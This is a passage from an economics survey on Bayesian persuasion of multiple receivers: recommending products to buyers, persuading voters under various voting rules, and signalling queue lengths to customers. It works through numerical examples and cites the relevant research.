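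If the seller's objective is submodular, a polynomial-time algorithm brings his average payoff close to at least 1 − 1/e of what the best single scheme would have earned over the same rounds. With payoffs between 0 and 1, he falls short of this benchmark by at most

(1 + K/2) / √T

per round, where T is the number of rounds and K is the number of different combinations of types that have appeared. After 10,000 rounds with ten combinations, the shortfall is at most 0.06. The algorithm avoids adjusting the probability of every set of adopters. It keeps one target payoff for each combination seen so far, raises the target for the latest one, and then looks for a scheme that approximately meets all the targets.

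The guarantee is useful only if K is small. Twenty buyers with two possible types each can have more than a million combinations of types. Castiglioni and colleagues argue that types are often highly correlated, so most combinations never occur. This is plausible if all buyers become more cautious in a recession, but less so if their tastes are unrelated.

The seller also has to see the buyers' types, whereas a shop usually sees only purchases. If a buyer ignores a recommendation, the seller learns only that her level is below the level he used, not how far below. An earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers needs to observe only the receiver's actions, but it handles one receiver at a time and takes exponential time.

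Under a standard assumption in computer science, no polynomial-time algorithm can get close to any fixed share of the benchmark for supermodular and anonymous objectives. The problem is hard even if the seller knows the probability of each combination of types. In Castiglioni and colleagues' hard cases, the seller needs at least two adopters, and only two receivers are potential buyers at any time. Each could have one of many types, and in the state that matters, an advertisement can win over only one type of each receiver. The seller therefore has to pick one type for each receiver so that both picks are right for as many pairs of potential buyers as possible. This is a version of *label cover*, which is NP-hard even to approximate.

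### Asking buyers for their type

Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, avoid this difficulty by letting the seller ask:

1. He offers each buyer a menu with one rule for each possible type. A rule states how often she will hear "adopt" in each state.
2. Each buyer picks the rule she likes best, which reveals her type if he has designed the menu well.
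3. He decides how to correlate the recommendations, keeping to the rule that each buyer picked.

The second step relies on the absence of externalities, which lets a buyer choose her own rule without knowing how the seller will treat anyone else. A shop might similarly let customers choose between frequent and selective recommendations.

The table shows what share of the best payoff polynomial-time methods can guarantee for several receivers, leaving out arbitrarily small losses:

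| Seller's objective | Types known | Only their probabilities known | Buyers report their types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermodular | All of it | No fixed share | All of it |
| Anonymous | All of it | No fixed share | All of it |
| Submodular | About 63% | About 63% | About 63% |

The seller still has to know how likely each combination of types is, and the running time grows with the number of possible combinations. The seller's best payoff is lower when he has to ask buyers for their types, because they may have a reason to lie. Suppose a buyer of level 0.5 gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one. If the seller uses her full level, her expected payoff is 0. If she pretends to have a level of 0.45, she gets better advice, and her expected payoff is 1/3 − 2/3 × 0.45 = 0.033. To keep her honest, the seller has to offer her an equally good expected payoff for reporting her true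 level.

*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) shows that with one receiver, two actions and payoffs that are linear in the state, a sender who asks the receiver's type can achieve only what he could with a single fixed scheme. These conditions cover a single buyer deciding whether to buy a product that is either good or bad.

With several buyers, asking about their tastes can help the seller even in this simple case. Suppose he needs at least one sale and has three potential customers. Two are interested and have persuasion levels of 0.5, and the third never buys, but he doesn't know which is which. If he asks, he can always make a sale by tossing a coin to choose which interested customer to persuade when the product is bad. The customers lose nothing by answering honestly, because their expected payoff is 0 with or without his advertisements.

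If the seller can't ask the three customers about their tastes, his best option is to recommend a bad product to one of them half the time and to two of them the other half, choosing the customers at random. He fails when he recommends it only to the uninterested customer, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Asking helps because the answers tell him which customers should not get the recommendation at the same time.

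### Methods for one buyer

Several other approaches deal with one buyer at a time. A seller who earns a fixed amount per sale can apply them to each buyer separately, because his objective is additive. Other sellers would still have to work out how to correlate their recommendations across buyers without knowing who will obey.

Vurankaya and Topcu's 2026 algorithm is for a seller whose buyer also reads reviews the seller can't see. As he makes his recommendation more reliable, the buyer follows it more often, and the rate jumps whenever the recommendation becomes strong enough to outweigh another kind of review. The seller can infer how negative that kind of review is from where the jump occurs, and how common it is from the jump's size. The algorithm finds the jumps by binary search. The number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the number of states and kinds of review, but computing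 the final scheme takes exponential time. The seller also has to know the buyer's payoffs, so the method doesn't help him if her tastes are unknown.

*Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a seller who knows the receiver's preferences but not her prior. The seller has data on what people with the same preferences chose in the past, but doesn't know what information they had. He treats every prior that could explain the data as possible and plans for the worst one.

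*Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) studies buyers who may not maximize expected utility. Simply recommending an action may not be enough to persuade them. In one example, four states are equally likely, and the buyer acts only if she is at least two-thirds sure that a particular one of the first three states has occurred. The sender has a separate signal for each of these three states, and sends one of the three at random in the fourth state. After any signal, the buyer is 75 percent sure of the corresponding state, so she always acts. If the sender merged the three signals into a single "adopt", she would learn nothing and never act. The same mathematics applies to a sender who wants to persuade a buyer whatever her type turns out to be.

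### Evidence from a recommendation platform

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment that followed more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a noncommercial film recommendation site, for six months. For each user, the researchers took the 750 films that the site rated highest and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. The researchers asked users what they expected of some films in the first two groups, which drew attention to films in the second group without recommending them. The third group was a control.

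Users watched about 1.2 percent of the control films, 1.4 percent of the films that were only brought to their attention, and 3.0 percent of those in the recommended group. Attention therefore explains only a small part of the effect. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations toward the site's prediction. A later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* by Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, also finds that information matters more than attention.

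These results support the idea that recommendations work by changing beliefs. But recommendations also led people to look for more information. Users opened the details page for about 5.7 percent of the films in the recommended group, compared with 1.2 percent of the control films. A seller whose customers look for more information after a recommendation faces the problem that Vurankaya and Topcu study.

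MovieLens had no reason to recommend films that users wouldn't like, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would keep taking the advice of a seller who recommends as many bad products as they will tolerate. No field experiment seems to have studied how a seller correlates private recommendations across buyers.

Sales records might help detect a seller who uses a buyer's full persuasion level. Mensch (2025), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, derives a test of whether one person's choices are consistent with an unseen sender persuading her optimally. The analyst needs to know her preferences and how often she chooses each action in each state. A researcher could apply such a test to one buyer at a time, but to find out whether the seller also coordinates his customers, the researcher would have to look at which of them bought the same bad products.

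## Voting

A lobbyist cares only whether enough people vote yes, whereas a seller usually cares how many people buy. If a proposal needs k approvals from n voters, the lobbyist's payoff V is 1 when at least k of them approve and 0 otherwise. This objective is anonymous but usually neither supermodular nor submodular, so he can't rely on the nested scheme. In a committee of three that decides by majority, he needs two votes, but that scheme would sometimes win all three and sometimes only one.

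### The chance of reaching the threshold

Let β be the probability that a bad proposal gets k approvals, and number the voters from the easiest to persuade to the hardest. As in the formula for anonymous objectives, at least k − j of the k approvals must come from outside the j easiest voters, so

β ≤ (a_(j+1) + … + a_n) / (k − j), for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1

and β is also at most 1. Arieli and Babichenko proved that the sender can reach the smallest of these limits.

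The sender sets β to the smallest limit and lowers any persuasion level above β to β. The levels still add up to at least kβ. If j voters had levels above β, they now contribute jβ, and when j is less than k, the rest contribute at least (k − j)β because β is no greater than the limit for that j. The sender then lowers the levels further until they add up to exactly kβ.

He then lays out the voters' intervals as in the spread scheme, but goes back to 0 when he reaches β instead of 1. The intervals cover the stretch from 0 to β exactly k times, and none is longer than β, so every point in that stretch belongs to exactly k different voters. When the proposal is bad, he draws a number between 0 and 1. If it falls below β, he recommends approval to the k voters whose intervals contain it, and otherwise he tells everyone to reject.

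When approval requires a majority in the three-receiver example, β is again 0.7. The sender cuts voter 1's level to 0.7, so her interval runs from 0 to 0.7. Voter 2's runs from 0 to 0.5, and voter 3's from 0.5 to 0.7. The sender therefore recommends approval to voters 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 and to voters 1 and 3 with probability 0.2.

| Scheme | Bad proposal passes | Any proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
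| Full disclosure | 0 | 0.333 |
| Best public scheme | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Nested or independent recommendations | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Best private scheme | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The sender would gain nothing if voter 1 became easier to persuade, because she already belongs to every winning pair and he still needs a second vote. Raising voter 2's or voter 3's level by 0.05 would raise his chance of passing a bad proposal by the same amount.

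If all voters have the same persuasion level a, the smallest limit is na/k. When a large electorate decides by simple majority, this limit is almost 2a. Suppose a third of proposals are good and the rest are bad, and voters gain as much from a good proposal as they lose from a bad one. Each voter's level is then 0.5, so the sender can pass nearly every proposal.

### Several candidates and many states

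Castiglioni and colleagues extend the threshold result to any number of states and candidates. They show that in each state, the sender only needs to recommend either his own candidate or the one the voter likes best in that state. He therefore chooses how often to recommend his candidate to each voter in each state. For any such choice, the formula gives his best chance of getting k votes in each state. These limits can be written as linear constraints, so he can find the best private scheme in polynomial time.

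Under plurality voting, the candidate with the most votes wins, so the sender also cares how the remaining votes split among the rivals. Castiglioni and colleagues' general method for several actions would check every possible combination of vote counts. Here they need only fix the number of votes for the sender's candidate and cap each rival at one vote fewer, so the method takes polynomial time even with many candidates.

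The proof that public signals make elections hard to approximate within any factor starts from another hard problem: given m sets, find k of them that have at least q elements in common. Castiglioni and colleagues turn it into an election between two candidates:

- Each element is a possible state, and all states are equally likely.
- Each set has one voter, who gains from the sender's candidate if the state is in her set and loses heavily if it isn't.
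- Each element has m voters, who support the candidate only if that state has a posterior probability of at least 1/q.
- The candidate needs k + mq votes.

At most q states can have a posterior of 1/q or more. With fewer than q such states, the candidate loses even if every other voter supports him. A winning signal must therefore leave exactly q equally likely states, and the sets of at least k set voters must contain all q of them. So the candidate has a chance of winning only if the original problem has a solution. If a method guaranteed even a tiny share of the best payoff, we could tell from its result whether that chance is zero.

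### Caring about one's vote or about the result

Public signals can still be very effective in a small election. Castiglioni and colleagues give an example with three voters and a candidate whose position on some issue is A, B or C with equal probability. Each voter likes a different position. She gets a payoff of 1 from the candidate if he holds that position and −1 if he doesn't, and −1/4 from his rival in either case.

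Without information, the candidate is worth −1/3 to each voter on average, so all three vote for the rival, who is worth −1/4. If the sender reveals the candidate's position, two of the three still vote for the rival. The sender can instead publicly rule out one of the two positions that the candidate doesn't hold, chosen by a coin toss. If the sender rules out B, the voters who like A and C each think there is an even chance that the candidate agrees with them. The candidate is then worth 0 to them, more than the rival, so both vote for him. The same holds if the sender rules out A or C, so the candidate always wins.

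Whether this hurts the voters depends on which candidate determines their payoffs. In the model without externalities, a voter's payoff comes from the candidate she votes for. Each voter chooses the sender's candidate two thirds of the time, for an average payoff of 0, and otherwise chooses the rival, for a payoff of −1/4. Her overall average is −1/12, better than the −1/4 she gets without information. But if the payoff comes from the candidate who wins, each voter gets −1/3, which is worse than she does without information.

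It is plausible that a voter gets a payoff from her own vote if she is a legislator who has to defend her voting record, or if she would feel ashamed of having supported a bad candidate. But most voters presumably also care who wins, so each person's vote affects other voters' payoffs, which is an externality.

An earlier paper also called *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara 2016) assumes that voters care only about the result. In its version of the example, a proposal gives one voter a payoff of 1.1 and the other two −1 each, while the status quo gives everyone 0. The same kind of public signal always produces a majority for the proposal, and every voter loses 0.3 on average.

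After a public signal, voters who are affected by one another's votes can still vote as if each of them alone decided the outcome. They all have the same information, so a voter learns nothing more from supposing that her vote will be decisive. The model without externalities therefore predicts votes correctly under public signals, even when it is wrong about who benefits. Under private signals, it can also predict votes incorrectly.

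### What a decisive vote reveals

*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) compares two kinds of voter who care about the result. A *sincere* voter acts as if her vote decided the result, so she has the same persuasion level as before. A *strategic* voter considers only the cases in which her vote would change the result.

Under the private scheme that passes 80 percent of proposals, all three voters approve a good proposal, so no single vote is decisive. When a bad proposal passes, exactly two voters approve it, so both of their votes are decisive. A strategic voter who is told to approve therefore knows that her vote matters only if the proposal is bad, and she rejects it. Economists call this the *swing voter's curse*, a term from the work of Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer.

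Kerman and colleagues look for schemes under which sincere voting is an equilibrium, meaning that no voter gains by voting differently when the others vote sincerely. In the three-receiver example, the sender can recommend approval to all three voters or to none. He recommends it to all three for every good proposal but, because of voter 3, for only a fifth of the bad ones. No single vote is decisive, so no voter can gain by disobeying. The proposal passes with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.467.

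The sender needs only two votes, though, and the best public scheme also still works when voters consider whether their votes are decisive. After its "approve" signal, voters 1 and 2 approve and voter 3 rejects, whether the proposal is good or bad. Voters 1 and 2 are both decisive in either state, so they learn nothing new from being decisive, and the sender still gets 0.667.

A private scheme can do slightly better if it also makes every approval decisive in both states:

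| Who hears "approve" | Good proposal | Bad proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0.44 |

Voter 1 hears "approve" for 70 percent of good proposals and 56 percent of bad ones, a bad-to-good ratio of 0.8, which is the highest she accepts. Voters 2 and 3 are also at their limits, 0.5 and 0.2. The proposal passes with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.56, or about 0.707. Solving the linear program with both the sincere and the strategic constraints shows that this is the maximum probability. Strategic voting therefore removes about 70 percent of what the sender gains from private signals in this example.

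Kerman and colleagues find the best scheme for any number of identical voters. In their example, a government proposes to ban cars on certain days, and a committee of three decides by majority. The ban is beneficial with probability 0.3, and each member supports it if, given what she has learned, she thinks it is beneficial with probability at least one half. Under the best public scheme, the ban passes with probability 0.6. With three separate studies, one for each member, it passes with probability 0.58.

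If the members vote sincerely, the government can get the ban passed with probability 0.75 by hiring two economists. An honest one tells the truth to one randomly chosen member. A partisan one tells the other two that the ban is beneficial whenever it is, and with probability 9/14 when it is harmful. If a harmful ban passes, it does so with exactly two votes, so strategic members would ignore the advice.

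Kerman and colleagues' remedy is to recommend a bad proposal to k + 1 voters instead of k. No vote is then decisive in either state. The extra approval uses up some of the voters' trust, so the sender can pass bad proposals less often. If p is the prior probability of a good proposal, it passes with the following probabilities, each capped at 1:

- public signals: 2p
- private signals, strategic voters, k below n: p × (n + k + 1)/(k + 1)
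- private signals, sincere voters: p × (n + k)/k

With p = 0.3 and a simple majority, this gives:

| Voters | Votes needed | Public | Private, strategic | Private, sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 101 | 51 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

One extra vote matters little in a large electorate, so the cost of satisfying strategic voters almost disappears.

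This result is fragile because the voters obey the sender only when they are certain that their votes don't matter. Suppose there are five voters, three votes are needed and a third of proposals are good. The scheme gets five approvals for a good proposal and four for some bad ones. Now let each person who hears "approve" forget to vote yes with probability 0.01. For a given approver to be decisive, two of the other four must forget if the proposal is good, but only one of the other three if it is bad. Being decisive is about 50 times as likely in the bad case, so a strategic voter should reject. Public schemes avoid this problem because the same number of people approve in both cases.

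### When strategic voters are easier to persuade

Strategic reasoning makes persuasion harder in these results only because Kerman and colleagues also require voters to be sincere. Without that requirement, it is an equilibrium for everybody to vote yes whatever they hear, unless the rule requires unanimity. No single vote is decisive, so nobody can gain by switching, and the proposal always passes. In the published version of their paper, *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters* (2023), Kerman and colleagues call this equilibrium unappealing and give it as their reason for focusing on sincere voting.

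Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, show that the sender can get arbitrarily close to certain approval even if every vote is sometimes decisive and every voter strictly prefers to follow the sender's recommendation. Certain approval is therefore more than a technicality that depends on votes that never matter. In their model, voters care only about the result, but a project can be good for one voter and bad for another.

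The idea is easiest to see with two voters who agree about what is good, when one approval is enough. Let ε be a small probability:

| Who hears "approve" | Good project | Bad project |
|---|---|---|
| Only voter 1 | ε | ε² |
| Only voter 2 | ε | ε² |
| Neither | ε² | ε |
| Both | the rest | the rest |

A voter who hears "approve" is decisive only if the other voter hears "reject". This is much more likely when the project is good, so she approves. A voter who hears "reject" is decisive only if the other voter also hears "reject". This is much more likely when the project is bad, so she rejects. The project still almost always passes, because votes are rarely decisive and the sender only has to make obeying optimal in the cases where they are. In all other cases, he can send whatever recommendations he likes.

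This scheme does not depend on persuasion levels. A sincere voter would learn almost nothing from "approve" and would vote no if she were initially skeptical. So persuasion levels limit the sender only if voters respond to their overall belief about the proposal, either because they care about their own vote or because they don't consider when it would be decisive.

**Unanimity.** If every voter must approve, a voter who hears "approve" is decisive exactly when everyone else hears it too. When all voters agree about which projects are good, Bardhi and Guo find that the sender does as well as if he faced only the most demanding voter. In the three-receiver example this gives 0.467, the same as in the model without externalities. Public and private signals are equally good for him.

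The result changes if each voter's evidence can depend only on how the project affects her. Bardhi and Guo think of the voters as regulators with separate areas of authority. An industry body prepares the evidence and can commit to disclosure rules before it knows which projects will come up. This makes commitment more plausible than it would be for a politician in a single referendum.

The best scheme then gives the most demanding voters the best information. In one example, three voters lose 31, 30 and 24 times as much from a project that is bad for them as they gain from one that is good. When the project is bad for a voter, the sender still recommends approval with probability 0.003 if she is the most demanding, 0.516 if she is the second and 1 if she is the third. The third voter always approves because she trusts the other two to stop bad projects. The sender gives the most demanding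 voter more information than she requires because this makes her approval more persuasive to the others.

**Costly votes.** In *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), voters care about the result, but each also bears a personal cost for voting for the sender's action, and this cost differs from voter to voter. Someone who knows that her vote won't change the result has no reason to vote yes, so it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to approve regardless of their information.

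The sender does better with private signals than with public ones in this model, and voters with low costs are more likely than others to support the action when it is wrong. Chan and colleagues also prove that the sender can't always win if no voter, deciding alone, would choose the action based on the prior. In an earlier version, *Discriminatory Persuasion* (2015), the sender's best scheme uses several winning coalitions. A voter belongs to more than one of them and can't tell from her signal which has formed.

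### Choosing the voting rule

A stricter rule gives the sender a reason to provide better information. Suppose the three voters in the running example care about the result and the sender uses public signals. The table gives each voter's average payoff compared with rejecting every proposal:

| Votes needed | Share of bad proposals passed | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
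| 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

Every voter does best under unanimity, including voter 1, who is the easiest to persuade. Good proposals pass under all three rules, but the sender has to exclude more bad ones when he needs voter 3's vote. Alonso and Câmara prove that all voters prefer unanimity whenever they rank the states in the same order and would agree on every decision if they knew the state. If only the first condition holds, a majority still prefers any stricter rule to a simple majority. Under a simple majority, the sender's influence never benefits more than a minority of voters.

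Private signals would make the majority row worse. If sincere voters followed the scheme that passes 70 percent of bad proposals, their average payoffs would be 0.07, −0.13 and −0.33.

*Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) considers members who can also collect information, at a cost, while a lobbyist tries to persuade them. It concludes that the most demanding member should decide alone. Any other voting rule is less likely to enact a good policy, more likely to enact a bad one, and makes every member spend more on information. In the running example, giving voter 3 sole control has the same effect as unanimity, since she already determines what the sender has to reveal. The case for a single decision-maker is weaker when members disagree about which policies are good. In Alonso and Câmara's example, where each voter likes a different state, a dictator would approve the one state that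 benefits her, which would harm the other two voters.

### Districts and unequal votes

Many elections require a candidate to win a majority of districts. For this setting, *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) introduces *semi-public* schemes, in which everyone in a district gets the same signal but different districts can get different ones. A candidate might send these signals through local newspapers or regional rallies.

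Suppose there are three districts, each with three sincere voters whose levels are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The sender is a candidate who needs two votes to win a district and two districts to win the election. With one signal per district, he can win each district in the bad state with probability at most 0.5, the level of its second-easiest voter. He can therefore treat the districts as three receivers with level 0.5. By the threshold formula, he wins two of them in the bad state with probability 1.5/2 = 0.75.

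| Type of signal | Wins in the bad state | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| One signal per district | 0.75 | 0.833 |
| Private | 1 | 1 |
| Private, but the election is a single vote of all nine | 0.9 | 0.933 |

With private signals, the sender can win each district with probability up to 0.7. He needs only 2/3, because he can pick two of the three districts at random each time and win both. He then wins with four votes out of nine, since he doesn't need to persuade anyone in the district he loses. If the same nine people voted in a single election, he would need five votes and would sometimes fail.

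Voters can also have unequal numbers of votes, like shareholders in a company. Kerman and Tenev study persuasion under such rules, where it matters who has the extra votes. In a variant of the three-receiver example, one voter has two votes and a proposal needs three of the four votes to pass. If voter 1 has the extra vote, the sender can still get 80 percent of proposals passed, because his best scheme already includes her in every winning pair. If voter 3 has it, he can get only 46.7 percent passed, because nothing can pass without her.

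### Large elections with informed voters

In all these examples, the sender is the voters' only source of information. In a real election, people also have experiences and opinions of their own. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a large electorate voting by majority rule is then very likely to make the right choice, because individual errors cancel out.

Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, show that a sender can still change the result by giving strategic voters additional information. That information can be almost public and almost always truthful. The strategy works because strategic voters respond to the rare cases in which the election is close, and the sender can choose what voters can infer from those cases. In a numerical example, the effect already appears with 17 voters.

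Unlike a sender who relies on persuasion levels, Heese and Lauermann's sender also doesn't need detailed knowledge of the voters' preferences or of what else they have heard. But he depends on voters who work out what a close election would imply. A sincere voter would instead use the nearly truthful information to vote for what she thinks is best.

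## Queueing

Each customer who joins a queue makes it longer for the next one, so earlier receivers' choices affect the state that later receivers face, whereas a voter's choice doesn't change whether a proposal is good. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms in Unobservable Queues* (Lingenbrink and Iyer, 2019) studies a provider who can see the queue and customers who can't, such as a call center and its callers.

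### Telling customers when to join

Customers arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per unit of time. A single server takes them in order of arrival. Service times are random and average one unit, and the time a service has already lasted does not help predict how much longer it will take. The state is therefore k, the number of people already there, including the one being served. A customer who joins stays until her service ends and gets u(k), which is net of a fixed price and falls as k rises, while a customer who leaves without joining gets 0. The provider commits to a rule that links his signals to k. He wants as many people as possible to join because each one pays the same price.

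Suppose λ is 1 and u(k) = 2.5 − (k + 1). The service is worth 2.5 to the customer after the price, each unit of time in the system reduces her payoff by 1, and she expects to spend k + 1 units there. She gains 1.5 by joining an empty queue and 0.5 by joining behind one person. She loses 0.5 behind two people, 1.5 behind three and 2.5 behind four.

If customers know nothing about k and join at rate x, a standard formula gives their average time in the system as 1/(1 − x) units. At x = 0.6 this is 2.5, so they are indifferent between joining and not joining. If more of them joined, the wait would be too long to be worth it, and if fewer did, everyone would want to join.

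If customers can see the queue, they join when k is 0 or 1, so the system never holds more than two people. Arrivals and services happen at the same rate, so the system holds zero, one and two people for a third of the time each. Customers join in the first two cases, so the joining rate is 0.667.

The provider does better by saying "join" when k is at most 3 and "leave" when it is 4. If everyone obeys, the queue spends a fifth of the time at each length from 0 to 4, and customers join at a rate of 0.8. To check that they obey, take each signal in turn. A customer who hears "join" thinks that 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, so her expected payoff is

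(1.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 0

A customer who hears "join" is indifferent and joins. A customer who hears "leave" knows four people are ahead of her and she would lose 2.5 by joining. If the provider also said "join" with four people ahead, the average payoff after "join" would fall to −0.5 and customers would ignore him.

| What customers learn | Long-run queue lengths | Joining rate | Average payoff per arrival |
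|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | k with probability 0.4 × 0.6^k | 0.6 | 0 |
| The exact length | 0 to 2, equally often | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Whether k is at most 3 | 0 to 4, equally often | 0.8 | 0 |

As with the judge, the best scheme leaves receivers no better off than if they learned nothing. A provider who doubts that indifferent customers will join can say "join" only up to k = 2. Customers then gain 0.5 on average by obeying, and the joining rate falls only to 0.75.

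*Strategic customer behavior in a queueing system with alternating information structure* (2019) cites a result by Chen and Frank that hiding the queue attracts more customers than showing it when the arrival rate is below some threshold, and fewer when it is above. In the example, both attract the same number of customers at an arrival rate of about 0.82.

### Choosing the long-run distribution

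Let π_k be the share of time that the queue has length k, and let s_k be the probability that the provider says "join" at that length. The condition for obeying "join" contains the product π_k s_k, in which both factors are unknown because the π's depend on the scheme. This would normally make the problem nonlinear. But in the long run the queue must grow from k to k + 1 as often as it shrinks from k + 1 to k, so

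λ π_k s_k = π_(k+1)

Lingenbrink and Iyer use this equation to remove the s's and let the provider choose the long-run distribution directly:

maximize π_1 + π_2 + π_3 + …

subject to Σ π_(k+1) u(k) ≥ 0

Σ (λ π_k − π_(k+1)) u(k) ≤ 0

π_(k+1) ≤ λ π_k for every k, with every π_k ≥ 0 and Σ π_k = 1

The objective is the share of time the server is busy. This equals the joining rate, since a busy server completes one service per unit of time on average. The first two constraints make customers obey "join" and "leave". The third ensures that each s_k is at most 1.

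The proof that a threshold is optimal, which appears in full in a thesis by Lingenbrink (2019), *Information Design in Service Systems and Online Markets*, has two steps:

1. The provider should always say "join" at lengths where customers would join anyway. This keeps the server busy more often, and customers who hear "join" are happier to obey. "Leave" then occurs only at lengths where joining would be a mistake.
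2. Suppose the provider sometimes says "leave" at one length but sometimes lets the queue grow well beyond it. He can say "join" more often at the shorter length and less often at longer ones. The server can stay equally busy this way, while customers who join have fewer people ahead of them.

Repeating the second step leads to a scheme in which the provider says "join" below some queue length and "leave" above it. He may have to randomize at the cutoff. If the service in the example were worth 2.7, he would say "join" up to k = 3 and, with probability 0.35, at k = 4.

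A threshold policy may not be optimal if customers pay different prices. In an example from Lingenbrink's thesis, customers of two types each arrive at rate 1. The first type pays 50, gains 1 by joining an empty queue, and loses 10 by joining behind one person. The second type pays 1, gains 1 if at most one person is ahead, and loses 9.5 behind two. The provider wants to keep the queue empty for the first type, so he tells the second type to leave when the queue is empty. They obey only if they are also told to leave often enough when the queue is long. When one person is in the queue, he therefore tells both types to join a tenth of the time, which makes queues of length two just common enough for the second type to obey. Unlike a sender with a fixed prior, this provider can use his signals to make bad states more frequent.

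Customers who dislike unpredictable waits can also complicate the scheme. In their study of risk-conscious buyers, Anunrojwong and colleagues find that customers' actions still follow a threshold, but the provider may again need several "join" signals.

If the provider can also choose the price, Lingenbrink and Iyer show that one fixed price with the best signals earns as much as prices that vary with the length of a visible queue. Suppose the service is worth 5 before the price and λ is still 1. With a visible queue, the provider's best policy is to charge 4 when nobody is there, charge 3 when one person is, and turn everyone else away. He earns (4 + 3)/3, or about 2.33, per unit of time. With a hidden queue, he can charge 3.5 and say "join" when k is 0 or 1. Two-thirds of customers join, so he also earns about 2.33. The best fixed price would earn him 2 if customers could see the queue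 and about 1.53 if they knew nothing about it.

### Does the model without externalities fit?

Given the queue length k, each customer's payoff depends only on the state and her own action, as Arieli and Babichenko require. The server takes people in order of arrival, so later customers can't delay anyone already in line, and earlier customers matter only because they count toward k. This would no longer be true under another service rule, such as picking the next customer at random, because every new arrival would then compete with those already waiting.

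Arieli and Babichenko also assume that the prior is fixed before anyone acts, which isn't true here. The provider can't get a joining rate above 0.8. If we took the queue lengths under full information as a fixed prior, we would wrongly predict that everyone joins without any persuasion, because a newcomer would find 0, 1 or 2 people equally often and would gain 0.5 on average by joining. But if everyone joined, the queue would grow without limit.

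Several results fail for this reason. A customer has no fixed persuasion level, because the prior odds change with the scheme. The provider's problem also doesn't split into one problem per customer, even though his objective is additive, because telling one customer to join changes the state for the next. He also can't freely choose how to correlate recommendations. Two customers who arrive in quick succession find queues of nearly the same length, so they usually get the same recommendation.

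Other results carry over. One signal per action is still enough when customers maximize expected utility, because merging signals doesn't change who joins at each queue length, so the long-run distribution of lengths stays the same. Customers in the example also don't have to guess how many others obey the threshold scheme. If some people ignore "join", the queue tends to be shorter when a customer hears it, so she has more reason to join. If some people ignore "leave", there may be more than four people ahead of her when she hears it, so she has more reason to leave.

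Leaks can still do harm. A customer who sees the provider's sign change from "leave" to "join" knows that exactly three people are there. She would lose 1.5 by joining, so she walks away.

### When the quality of service is uncertain

A provider with unlimited capacity and a service of unknown quality would fit Arieli and Babichenko's model exactly, because chance would determine the quality once and no customer would delay another. In *Optimal Queue Length Information Disclosure When Service Quality is Uncertain*, Guo, Haviv and colleagues (2022) study an intermediate case, where quality is high or low with a fixed prior but customers still have to queue. Before learning the quality, the provider commits to how often he will show or hide the queue for each quality level.

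In one example, the service is worth 2 with probability 0.33 and 1 otherwise. Customers arrive at rate 0.5, the server can handle 1.1 customers per unit of time, and waiting costs 1 per unit of time.

| Provider's rule | Average joining rate |
|---|---|
| Always show the queue | 0.344 |
| Always hide it | 0.348 |
| Hide it if quality is high, show it if quality is low | 0.395 |
| Hide it if quality is high, and 24.6 percent of the time if quality is low | 0.421 |

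The last rule works like the prosecutor's investigation. A hidden queue is the favorable signal and raises the probability of high quality to 2/3. The service is then worth 1.67 on average, which equals the expected cost of waiting if everyone joins, so everyone does. A visible queue means that quality is low, and customers join only if no one is ahead of them.

Guo and colleagues use a version of the concave closure to find the best rule for showing or hiding the queue. They graph the joining rate against customers' belief about quality, once for a visible queue and once for a hidden one, and look for the highest line that connects a point on each graph. The provider should always hide the queue in a small enough market and always show it in a large enough one. In between, a random rule is often best in their numerical examples. A planner who wants to maximize welfare may also want to randomize,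 although showing the queue is best in the classic model with known quality.

The fixed prior on quality makes this geometric method possible, but customers still affect one another, because each person's expected wait when the queue is hidden depends on how many others join. The provider could do better by combining the two kinds of persuasion. When quality is low, he could hide the queue and recommend joining whenever it is empty and about a quarter of the time when one person is there. This would raise the joining rate for low quality from 0.344 to 0.369, and the overall average from 0.421 to about 0.434.

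### Persuading people to leave

A provider who cares about his customers usually has the opposite problem, which is that too many people join. Che and Tercieux (2023) explain in *Optimal Queue Design* that customers ignore the delay they cause for later arrivals. In the first example, the average payoff per arrival is 0.667 when everyone sees the queue, but it would be 0.75 if people joined only when nobody was there.

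The provider can't achieve an average payoff of 0.75 through recommendations. If he said "leave" whenever someone was there, the queue would never have more than one person in it. Anyone who heard "leave" would then know that exactly one person was there and would join for a gain of 0.5. His best policy is to say "leave" half the time when one person is there and always when two are, which raises the average payoff only to 0.7.

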